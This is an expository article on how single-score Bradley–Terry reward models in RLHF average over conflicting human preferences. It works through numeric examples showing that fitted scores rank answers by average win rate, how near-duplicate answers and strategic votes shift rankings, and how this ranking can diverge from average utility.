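# How a Single Reward Score Averages Over Conflicting Values

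## Pairwise choices, noise and the single reward score

A reward model assigns a single number to each possible answer from an AI system. Developers fit it to records of which answers people preferred, then train the system to produce answers that score well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT and still shapes how chatbots write. The people who supply the preferences often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier choices. Because the reward model gives each answer only one number, fitting it settles every such conflict, usually without anyone deciding how.

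### From choices to a trained model

Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. By 2026, this method is one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass a program's check. They rely on preferences where no such check exists, as with tone or tact.

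Lambert gives a typical example in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Two chatbots were both asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets, and the other wrote looser verse with a line about the fish's three-second memory. Neither poem is the correct answer. A person who picks one makes a pairwise comparison, and the only data collected is that choice.

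Interfaces differ in the answers they allow. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale whose middle point means a tie, and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, that has no middle, so a reader who cannot rank the poems must still lean towards one. Developers then usually discard how strong the preference was and keep only which option won. A question that allows only "a" or "b" is a forced choice, and most reward models learn from data in that form.

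Developers pool comparisons from many people without a record of who made each choice or why. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number.

### Random utility and the Bradley–Terry formula

The statistics are much older than chatbots. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility, a random term is added at the moment of choice, and the person picks the option with the higher total. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a version in 1927 in which the random terms follow a normal distribution. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, built a theory on the rule that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. In a 1974 paper, the economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical tool for studying choices such as how people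 travel to work. McFadden's account in ACCESS Magazine starts from a distribution of tastes. As the cost of one alternative rises, different people switch at different points, so an observer sees probabilities. The random term has therefore long had two meanings, variation in judgment in Thurstone's model and differences between people in McFadden's account, and the algebra is the same for both.

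The version that reward models use takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of option a. The chance that a beats b is

p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

This formula follows from a random utility model if the random terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because the difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If the gap is 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. The higher-scoring option's chance rises to 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, with a gap of 1, and to 88% with a gap of 2.

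To fit the scores, developers minimise the log loss, which is −log p(winner, loser) for each recorded choice. Suppose the couplets score 1 higher than the looser poem. The loss is then 0.31 each time someone picks the couplets and 1.31 each time someone picks the other poem. If a share p of the choices goes to the couplets and the gap is d, the average loss has slope 1/(1 + exp(−d)) − p, which is zero exactly when the predicted chance equals the observed share. That gives d = log(p/(1 − p)). A vote of 73 to 27 gives a gap of almost exactly 1, and a vote of 50 to 50 gives a gap of 0, whatever the voters' reasons. With three or more options, the scores cannot always match every vote at once, and the best-fitting scores rank the options by their average win rate.

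Real data are sparser than in this example. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast the formula's use in Chatbot Arena with its use in reward modelling. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from anonymous models, had collected more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, over 26,000 for each. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the data would not contain a 73-to-27 vote on the goldfish poems. The network has to infer a score from features that the poems share with other answers, and a conflict appears, if at all, as one person's choice on one prompt conflicting with someone else's choice on a similar prompt.

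Developers then train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Take two poems that the original model was equally likely to write, with scores 1 apart. At β = 1 the trained model favours the higher-scoring poem by 73 to 27, just as the voters did. At β = 5 it favours that poem by about 148 to 1, so a divided vote can produce a model that behaves almost as if the voters had all agreed.

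### The usual reading: noise around one utility

Sun and colleagues list the assumptions needed for the formula to describe annotators, the people who make the comparisons. Every answer has a true utility, which is the same for everybody. Each annotator sees that utility through a personal bias and picks whichever answer looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases towards two answers follows the standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every pair. The differences in bias must therefore be spread as widely for two recipes for boiled rice as for two answers about abortion, and they cannot cluster into two opposed groups.

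Halpern and colleagues write that people who use the formula usually treat annotators as interchangeable and conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common ground truth. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find the same idea in the pipeline as a whole, which rests on the assumptions that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree.

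Treating minority votes as mistakes is often fine. If one answer names the wrong capital of France and the vote goes 95 to 5 against it, the five votes were probably mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that tasks with clear differences in quality plausibly meet the assumptions. They also accept that someone who picks a over b in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for a, and that training on that preference can be defensible. But votes can also split for reasons that have little to do with mistakes.

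### Other reasons for a split vote

An even vote can come from disagreement, where different people rank the same two options in opposite ways. For example, one flatmate always sleeps with the window open and the other always with it shut. Each would give the same answer every time if asked ten times, but their pooled answers would split evenly between open and shut.

A single person can be indifferent between two options. A shopper who sees two identical tins of tomatoes values them equally and takes whichever is nearer. If one tin is a penny cheaper, the shopper takes that one. This sensitivity to any small improvement is the distinguishing feature of indifference.

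When two options are incomparable, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. So the person neither ranks one career above the other nor values them equally. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Luce presented a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Luce, one of the founders of the mathematics behind reward models, therefore knew of the problem a year before he published his book on choice probabilities.

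Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Ruth Chang holds that "better", "worse" and "equal" leave out a fourth relation, parity. In her view, Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, so they can be compared even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. John Broome thinks the comparison is merely vague, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Others suspect that one option is better and we cannot tell which. Chang reserves "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation at all, which would exclude parity. A wider sense that includes parity is more useful for choice data, because all parties can accept that someone may hesitate between two options and go on hesitating after one of them gets slightly better.

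That behaviour can show up in one person's repeated choices. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, consider someone who splits evenly between x and y, and between x and z, yet always picks y over z. Indifference cannot explain this pattern, because x cannot be exactly as good as both y and z if y is better than z. If x is the clarinet, z the law and y the law with a small rise in pay, this is Raz's example expressed as choice frequencies. Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce the pattern either. The even splits require r(x) = r(y) and r(x) = r(z), so r(y) = r(z), which predicts an even split between y and z. Ok and Tserenjigmid also point out that choices consistent with indifference may still have some other cause.

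Votes can also split because the criterion changes. Someone picks a restaurant for its price on Monday and for its quiet on Friday, with firm reasons both times. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations stand out, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. The criterion can also differ between people. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third looks for advice to act on. Their votes conflict, but they might agree completely about which answer is more supportive. A clearer question would then resolve the conflict, whereas a real difference in values might call for different answers to different users.

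Hard comparisons add more noise. An annotator who skims two long contracts and misses the one clause that differs will choose more or less at random, however much the clause matters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models this and warns against treating a weak signal as real indifference. Its case study of Chatbot Arena votes found cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, beyond what sampling noise would produce. No single score per option can represent a cycle. The cycles are consistent with limited attention, but other variation in how people judge might also produce them.

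### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put many of these causes into one framework. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. Let u(a,z) be the utility of option a in context z. For each comparison, z is a random draw from some distribution D. The chooser picks the option with the higher utility given that z, and a tie counts as half a choice for each side. The share of pooled choices that go to a is then

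p(a,b) = P[u(a,z) > u(b,z)] + ½ P[u(a,z) = u(b,z)],

where the probabilities are over z. The data show who won and never show z.

Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its makers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Here z is the user's income. Suppose that 80% of users come from richer families and prefer other content, while the remaining 20% prefer the grant information. On this pair alone, the fit scores the other content higher by log 4, or about 1.4, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This may hurt poorer students a great deal while helping richer ones only a little, but the formula includes only which option each user chose, not how much the choice matters to them.

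The variable z can stand for many other things. Some developers have merged comparisons that reward helpfulness with comparisons that reward refusing harmful requests, in which case z is the instruction the annotator was following. If z is a normally distributed error drawn anew for each option, the framework reduces to Thurstone's model. Noise is therefore one kind of hidden context, and the usual reading in effect assumes that no other kind matters.

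The formula represents incomparability less well. Once z is fixed, u gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied. This is the completeness axiom, one of the conditions in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem on when a single utility function can represent a person's preferences. Lambert regards that theorem as RLHF's justification for a single score, and thinks that essentially none of its conditions hold there. The formula can represent the choice of the person torn between the law and the clarinet as a tie, but then that person looks the same as the shopper with two tins. Alternatively, z can switch between income and artistry from one occasion to the next, but then one undecided person looks the same as a group of decided people who disagree.

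Either description may predict the votes well enough. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices fix only the overall split, not whether it comes from passing noise, lasting disagreement or a suppressed "neither". But one person's incomparability may disappear when the interface demands an answer, while disagreement between people may disappear when someone pools the answers or fits the scores. It is therefore an open question whether a single reward score erases both by the same mechanism.

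## Why the fitted score ranks options by their average win rate

The fitted scores rank options by Borda score, which is an option's average win probability against the other options in the set. This holds if people compare every pair equally often, the model can give each option any score, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

### The proof

Take a set of n options, and let q(a,b) be the chance of a beating b that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the scores. If every pair appears equally often, the log loss to minimise is the sum, over all pairs, of

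−p(a,b) log q(a,b) − p(b,a) log q(b,a).

Now raise r(a) a little and hold the other scores fixed. Only the pairs that include a matter. For each of them the slope of the loss is q(a,b) − p(a,b), the predicted share minus the observed share, just as it was for the two goldfish poems. The slope of the whole loss is the sum of these differences over all of a's opponents. Because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), it is lowest where this slope is zero for every option at once:

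Σ q(a,b) = Σ p(a,b), summing over every b other than a.

Each option's predicted wins across all its opponents therefore add up to its observed wins. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong, as long as each option's errors cancel. This match is specific to the logistic formula. In Thurstone's model, which uses the normal curve, the slope multiplies each pair's error by a factor that depends on the gap in scores, so the totals need not match.

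It remains to show that more wins mean a higher score. There is a small obstacle: a plays against b and c, while b plays against a and c, so they face different opponents. To remove it, let every option also play one drawn match against itself, which adds half a win to both sides of the equation. All n options now face the same field. Let F(t) be the total number of wins that the formula predicts for an option with score t against that field:

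F(t) = Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(c)))), summing over all n options c.

Every term of F(t) increases with t, so F does too. The matching condition gives F(r(a)) = ½ + (a's observed wins), and the same equation holds for b with the same F. So r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when a has more observed wins than b, that is, a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem in much this way.

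If one option wins every comparison, there is no best fit, because the loss keeps falling as that option's score goes to infinity. Developers can prevent this with a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(a)², which pulls all scores towards zero. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that each option's observed average win rate then equals its predicted average win rate plus λr(a). This sum rises with the score, so the scores still rank options by their observed average win rate.

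Neither step of the proof depends on why p(a,b) has its value. Someone who cannot rank two options and picks one at random adds, on average, half a win to each. If two people with firm, opposite views each choose once, each option gets one win, which is also half a win per choice. The fitted scores are therefore the same in both cases.

### A result with many discoverers

Jean-Charles de Borda, an 18th-century French mathematician, proposed that voters rank all the candidates and that candidates earn points based on their place in each ranking. With n candidates, a voter's favourite gets n points, the next gets n − 1, and so on. The points a candidate gets from one voter are one more than the number of rivals the voter ranks below that candidate, so total points and average win rate put the candidates in the same order.

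The link with fitted scores is also old. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of predicted and observed wins to Ernst Zermelo, who rated tournament players by maximum likelihood in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels restated it for round-robin tournaments in 1969. These writers assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model, in which case the order by wins is also the order of the players' true strengths.

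In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues compared Zermelo's ranking with Borda voting and stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal published similar results in machine learning in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues credited them and extended the result to the case that matters for human feedback, in which choices have hidden context and the Bradley–Terry model may be a very inaccurate description of how they arose.

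### Three options

An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the theorem works when people disagree. 60% of people value option a at 10, and the rest value it at 0. 90% value option b at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values option c at 2. Each person picks the option they value more, so a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time.

Option a beats both b and c, and it has the highest expected utility, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c. But its Borda score is only 0.60, the average of 0.6 and 0.6, while b's is 0.65, the average of 0.4 and 0.9. Option c scores 0.25. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a drawn match of each option against itself, which gives 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, and the same order. Option b scores highest because its win rate against c is 30 points higher than a's, which outweighs its 20-point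 loss to a.

Setting r(a) = 0 and solving the matching equations gives r(b) = 0.146 and r(c) = −1.03. The fitted scores then predict these shares:

| Contest | Observed share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

Every prediction is off by about 14 points, but every option's total is exactly right. The prediction for a against b is on the wrong side of one half. More data would not fix these errors, because the table already assumes unlimited data.

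When majority preferences form a cycle, the fitted scores can all be equal. Suppose that a third of people rank the options a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the last third rank them c, a, b. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Each option is preferred to one alternative by two thirds of people and to the other by one third, so all the Borda scores are one half and all the fitted scores are equal. The scores would be the same if everyone were indifferent, although each person in this example has a firm ranking.

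### How training widens the gap

The score difference of 0.146 between a and b predicts a vote of only about 54 to 46, but the next stage of training can turn it into a much stronger preference for b. As described earlier, the ideal trained model multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(βr), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the original model was equally likely to produce a and b, the trained model produces b about 1.16 times as often as a at β = 1, about 4.3 times as often at β = 10, and more than 1,400 times as often at β = 50.

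So although a 60% majority favors a, the trained model almost always produces b. Developers might not notice, because the reward rises throughout training. If the original model produced each of the three options a third of the time, its average value to people would be 3.6. Training with β = 1 raises this to about 4.0, mostly by making c rarer. By β = 10 the value has dropped to 3.4, lower than before training, and it approaches 2.8 as the model comes to produce only b.

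Halpern and colleagues point out that, in this ideal case, whichever of two answers has the higher Borda score gains more from training, relative to its starting probability. If the Borda scores put two answers in the wrong order, training therefore shifts the chatbot toward the worse answer relative to the better one, and a larger β makes that shift larger.

### Which pairs people compare

People rarely compare every pair of options equally often. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem without that assumption, for the case where both options in each comparison are drawn at random from some distribution. The Borda score is then an option's win rate against an opponent drawn from that distribution, so opponents that are drawn more often count for more.

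In the three-option example, changing how often c is drawn is enough to change the winner. Option b leads because it beats c by a large margin, so b scores higher than a when c makes up more than a quarter of the draws and lower when c makes up less. The winner changes even though people's opinions of a and b stay the same and most people like c less than either.

The theorem can fail completely if some pairs appear more often than such random draws would produce. Predicted wins still match observed wins, but options now face different mixes of opponents, so the second half of the proof no longer works. If developers never ask anyone to compare a with b, the fit uses only each option's record against c, and it puts b above a by about 1.8. If they leave out the comparison of b with c instead, a ranks first and b ties with c.

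Sports leagues use this kind of fit because it works even when some teams never play each other, and it gives teams credit for a hard schedule. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, any set of pairs that connects all the options leads to the same scores with enough comparisons. When people disagree in ways that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent, the scores also depend on which pairs are compared. In human feedback, those pairs often depend on the language model that wrote the answers, since developers usually compare answers that it happened to produce.

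### Near-duplicates

Language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words, which is a second way the set of options can affect the result. Adding one exact copy of a to the example makes a and b tie, and adding two puts a in the lead. Adding two copies of b instead also puts a in the lead, because most people prefer a to b, so each copy is another opponent that a usually beats.

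Procaccia and colleagues call such copies clones. They require that adding a near-copy of an answer barely change the existing rewards, and that the two versions get almost the same reward. They prove that the standard fit doesn't meet these requirements. They also ran an experiment with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and judged them, playing three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A neural network trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art came first. Each description appeared in only one comparison, as in ordinary reward modelling, so the effect doesn't need the many repeated votes that the theorem assumes.

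Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. When a near-copy of an answer is added, the two versions divide the original's share, and the other answers' weights change only a little. With these weights, the rewards for the three Paris topics stayed roughly the same. But someone has to decide what "close" means. A program may treat two medical answers that differ by one decimal point as near-copies, even though the difference matters to a patient. Procaccia and colleagues say that the experiment, which used simulated annotators and deliberately distinct topics, does not show how common the problem is in practice.

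*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard whose rankings also come from a Bradley–Terry fit. In the study, adding copies of a well-chosen third model could move a target model up the ranking, often by several places. The best model to copy is one that usually loses to the target and usually beats the target's rivals.

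Duplicates can help a company even when all voters agree. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all voters share one true Bradley–Terry model, so unlimited votes would produce the correct ranking. With limited votes, a company that enters the same chatbot twice gets two chances of a lucky run. The margins are small enough for this to work. When the paper was written, the top model on the site won only 58% of its contests with the model in 20th place. More votes remove this advantage, but not the effect in the Paris example, which comes from disagreement.

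### When answers share their scores' parameters

The proof also assumes that the model can set each option's score freely. Real reward models compute scores from features of the answers, so changing one answer's score changes the scores of others. This can break a guarantee that seems safe.

With free scores, the fitted ranking always preserves a unanimous preference. If everyone has a consistent ranking and prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some third option also prefers a to it. Option a therefore does at least as well as b against every other option and beats b outright, which gives it the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting reward can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less.

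*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains a construction with three answers placed on two scales, which we can call detail and warmth. Answer a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has none of either. One group of voters wants more of both, so it ranks the answers a, b, c. The other group wants less detail and does not care about warmth, so it ranks them c, b, a.

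Suppose the first group casts two thirds of the votes. The best-fitting scores then fall by the same amount from a to b as from b to c. Detail changes by one unit in each step, and warmth changes by one unit only in the second. Since the two drops are equal, detail must account for the whole drop in both steps, and warmth gets a weight of zero.

We now add a close copy of each answer. The copy of c has slightly less detail and slightly more warmth, say −0.01 and 0.02. Both groups prefer this copy to c, the first because its total is higher and the second because it has less detail. But adding the copies barely changes the weights, so the reward still depends almost entirely on detail, and the copy scores lower than c.

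The two versions of c are so alike that ranking them wrongly barely increases the loss, so the fit depends mostly on the larger differences between other answers. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. When voters disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two scores increases the loss whichever answer scores higher. This limits how far apart the scores can be overall, and the largest gaps go to comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences.

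A more flexible model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that failures remain possible for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the networks' parameters stay within suitable bounds. Their polynomial examples need more answers as the degree rises, with eight for degree 2 and 14 for degree 3. These results do not show that large reward models often overrule unanimous votes, which are rare anyway when there are many annotators.

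For rewards that are weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy restore unanimity, under suitable assumptions, by spreading comparisons evenly over all directions in the feature space and making the differences equally large. Real answers aren't distributed this evenly, but developers can choose or reweight comparisons to get closer. Majority preferences can still lose even under the ideal arrangement.

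### Keeping only the majority's answer

Some developers ask several people about each pair and record only the majority's choice. This replaces every p(a,b) above one half with 1 and every p(a,b) below one half with 0. An option's average win rate is then the share of its contests that it wins, regardless of margin. The Copeland rule ranks options by this share.

In the three-option example, a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none, so the order becomes a, b, c. The fit needs some penalty on large scores here, because a now wins every recorded comparison. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that with majority labels the reward model always gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others by a majority, if there is one. The ordinary fit does not guarantee this, and in the example it does not rank a first.

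Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary practice often has the same effect. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so every observed share is already 0 or 1. They suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well despite breaking many of the rules that voting theorists care about.

A weakness of that explanation is that one person's choice is a random draw from the population and may not match the majority's. In the example, if each pair gets a single label, the chance that a wins both of its pairs is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Over repeated draws, a averages 1.2 wins and b averages 1.3, which is the Borda order again. A network that learns from thousands of similar pairs with one label each will tend to average over the draws similarly. The guarantee applies to the majority in the recorded labels, which is certain to match the majority of people only if each pair is labeled by a true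 majority vote.

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that the standard loss always favours the majority's choice when fitted to one pair alone, and that the Borda order appears only when one set of scores must fit many pairs. They propose other losses in which the size of a win soon stops mattering, so the fit behaves more like the Copeland rule.

Majority labels discard the margin of a vote, so 51 to 49 counts the same as 99 to 1. If a hundred people all find two answers incomparable and choose at random, one answer will probably get a few more votes, and the label will record a clear win. The ordinary fit uses the near-even split itself instead of a single winner.

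### Is the average win rate a good rule?

Suppose an office of 100 people is ordering lunch. Of these, 51 prefer curry to pizza and pizza to salad, and the other 49 prefer pizza to salad and salad to curry. Curry wins a majority against either alternative, but almost half the office likes it least. Pizza is everyone's first or second choice, and it wins under the Borda rule with a score of 0.745, against 0.51 for curry and 0.245 for salad.

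The main argument for the rule is that it favours options that most people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority loves and a large minority dislikes. Halpern and colleagues describe it as choosing the consensus or compromise response, and cite the economist Eric Maskin's 2025 article on Borda's rule in support. Developers may want a compromise for a chatbot that must give similar answers to millions of people. The rule also uses some information that a simple majority vote doesn't use. For example, the 49 pizza supporters put salad between pizza and curry, which is a hint, though not proof, that they dislike curry quite strongly.

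The same tendency can make answers bland. A strange, funny poem that 45% of readers love and the rest hate may lose to a forgettable one that nobody minds. In the three-option example, b is worth only 3 to most people, while a is worth 10 to a majority. We could call b a fair compromise or a mediocre answer that won because it beat a weak alternative. We can't tell from the comparisons alone which description is right, because they don't record how much anyone gained or lost.

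People can also gain under Borda scoring by misreporting their preferences. Suppose that the 51 curry supporters truthfully rank curry first but claim to like salad more than pizza. Curry still scores 0.51, but salad rises to 0.50 and pizza falls to 0.49, so the office orders curry. Fleisig and colleagues found the same effect in the leaderboard data, where strategic votes between two other models could raise a target model's rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have a similar incentive to misreport. A paid annotator who sees one pair at a time and does not know the other options would find this hard to exploit. A company with a model on a public leaderboard has more to gain and can vote repeatedly.

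Other ways of combining preferences have the same weakness. MaxMin-RLHF fits separate rewards for different groups and then optimises for the group that is worst off. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a case with two annotators and two answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to both annotators, while the second is worth 0.75 to one and 0.375 to the other. If both are honest, the method chooses the first answer because its lowest value is higher. But the annotator who prefers the second answer can get it by misreporting, and gains 0.25.

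## When average win rate departs from average utility

A reward model's fitted scores rank options by Borda score rather than by expected utility, which is the mean of an option's utility over people or over whatever else the hidden context includes. The two rankings often agree, but they can differ because a vote counts once whether the voter cares a little or a great deal.

### From utilities to percentiles

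Option a's percentile for one person is the share of the other options that the person values less than a, with a tie counting as half. Someone who likes a best gives it a percentile of 1, and someone who likes it least gives it 0. The Borda score averages p(a,b) over a's opponents, and each p(a,b) is already an average over hidden contexts z, such as people. Taking the two averages in the opposite order gives

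Borda score of a = E[percentile of a among the utilities in context z],

where E is the mean over z. Siththaranjan and colleagues set this identity beside expected utility, which is E[u(a,z)]. The only difference is that the Borda score turns each person's utilities into percentiles before averaging. In the earlier three-option example, the 60% of people who value a at 10 give it a percentile of 1 and the rest give it 0, so its Borda score is 0.60. It would still be 0.60 if those people valued a at 10,000.

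Percentiles compress the utility differences among the options a person likes or dislikes most. Suppose one person's utilities are roughly normally distributed. Improving an option from average to one standard deviation above average moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Improving it from two standard deviations above average to three moves it only from the 97.7th percentile to the 99.9th. The person gains the same utility each time, but the first improvement adds about 16 times as much to the Borda score.

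If everyone's utilities lie at even intervals over the same range, a percentile is just a rescaled utility, and the Borda order matches the order of expected utility. If the ranges differ, percentiles stretch or shrink them all to the same length. Someone who would be devastated by the worst option then has no more influence than someone who barely minds it. Some people would defend this as one person, one vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it can neglect a minority with a great deal at stake, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

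*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of readers. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second group swaps the values for long and short. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an expected utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium. But medium is nobody's last choice, and if readers always pick what they value more, its Borda score (its average win rate against the other lengths) is 0.67, against 0.42 for each of the others.

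Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible answers as options and used a choice model to estimate how much Republican-leaning, Democratic-leaning and other respondents valued each one. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, while "not too likely", the second or third preference of every group, had the highest Borda score. They selected this question for the example, although they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. The utilities are also model estimates, so the example shows that the two rankings can differ under realistic divisions of opinion, but not how often they do.

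### When the two orders agree

The deviation ε(a) is option a's utility in a random context minus its expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by expected utility if these deviations are independent across options and all have the same distribution. They also assume a mild technical condition, that the difference between two deviations can fall arbitrarily close to zero on either side.

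Option a beats b when ε(b) − ε(a) is smaller than a's lead in expected utility. Because ε(b) − ε(a) has the same distribution for every pair, p(a,b) depends only on that lead and never falls as the lead grows. Of any two options, the one with higher expected utility therefore does at least as well against every shared opponent and wins more than half of their direct contests, so its Borda score is higher.

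The assumption is plausible when deviations are slips of judgment. An annotator who skims five drafts of the same recipe may misjudge each one by a similar amount, and knowing the error on one draft would do little to help predict the error on the next. The assumption doesn't require the errors to follow a normal or logistic distribution.

Differences in taste are less likely to be equally spread for every option or independent across options. In the three-option example, the standard deviation of utility is 4.9 for a, 0.6 for b and zero for c, because people disagree most about a and not at all about c. Tastes also affect several options at once, since a reader who loves detail will value every detailed answer more than the average reader does. This dependence is harmless if it shifts all of a person's utilities equally. If someone values everything 2 points higher than others do, the 2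 points cancel in every comparison.

### The Pell Grant again

The assumption fails badly for the college-admissions chatbot, because information about the Pell Grant matters far more to some students than to others. Suppose seeing it in place of other content lowers each richer student's utility by 1 unit and raises each poorer student's by 10. If 80% of students are richer, showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but students still vote 80 to 20 against it. Showing it raises average utility whenever each poorer student gains more than 4 units, but the vote would be the same even if each gained 1,000.

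Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with regression on numerical utilities. If every student could report each answer's value on a common scale, a least-squares fit would converge to the expected utility and give the grant information the higher score.

The majority can also be on the side of expected utility in every pair and still lose, as it does in the three-option example.

### Noisy choosers

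People make more mistakes when two options are close in value to them, so their votes partly reflect how strongly they feel. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. Someone with a utility gap of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and someone with a gap of 4 picks it 98% of the time. A stronger preference therefore produces more votes, but the increase shrinks as the rate approaches 100%.

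Let 70% of people value a at 1 less than b, and let 30% value it at 4 more. The mean gap is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5 in favour of a. If the reward model averaged utilities, it would predict that a wins 62% of the votes. The actual share is

0.7 × 0.269 + 0.3 × 0.982 = 0.483,

and the fitted gap is log(0.483/0.517), or about −0.07. The fit therefore prefers b. No increase in the minority's enthusiasm can change this, because even if all of them chose a every time, its share would reach only 48.8%.

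The error arises because the average of a curve differs from the curve at the average. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled share as

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, m is the mean gap and V is the variance of the gap across people. When m is positive, σ″(m) is negative, so disagreement lowers the share. Here V is 5.25 and the approximation gives 0.47, close to the true 0.483.

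When gaps are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, so the fitted gap is close to the mean gap. If we divide every gap in the example by ten, the mean gap is 0.05 and the fitted gap is 0.048. "Averaged utility" is therefore a fair description for a population whose members all choose almost at random, but it becomes less accurate as people choose more consistently.

The amount of noise in people's choices can even determine which option ranks first. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half of the people value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest mean utility, 5 against 4.5 for the first. But if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer has the higher Borda score, 0.536 against 0.511. If their utilities stay the same but their choices become noisier, as though every gap in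 utility were half as large, the second answer leads by 0.534 to 0.520.

### Why no other fit can recover the average

Changing the loss function cannot solve this in general, because pooled comparisons do not determine expected utility. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone, and consider two populations whose members always choose the option they value more. In the first, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its expected utility is +1. In the second, b is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, so its expected utility is −1. In both populations, half the people choose b and half choose a. An algorithm that receives only the pooled votes gets the same data from each population, however many votes it collects, so any ranking it returns is wrong for at least one of them.

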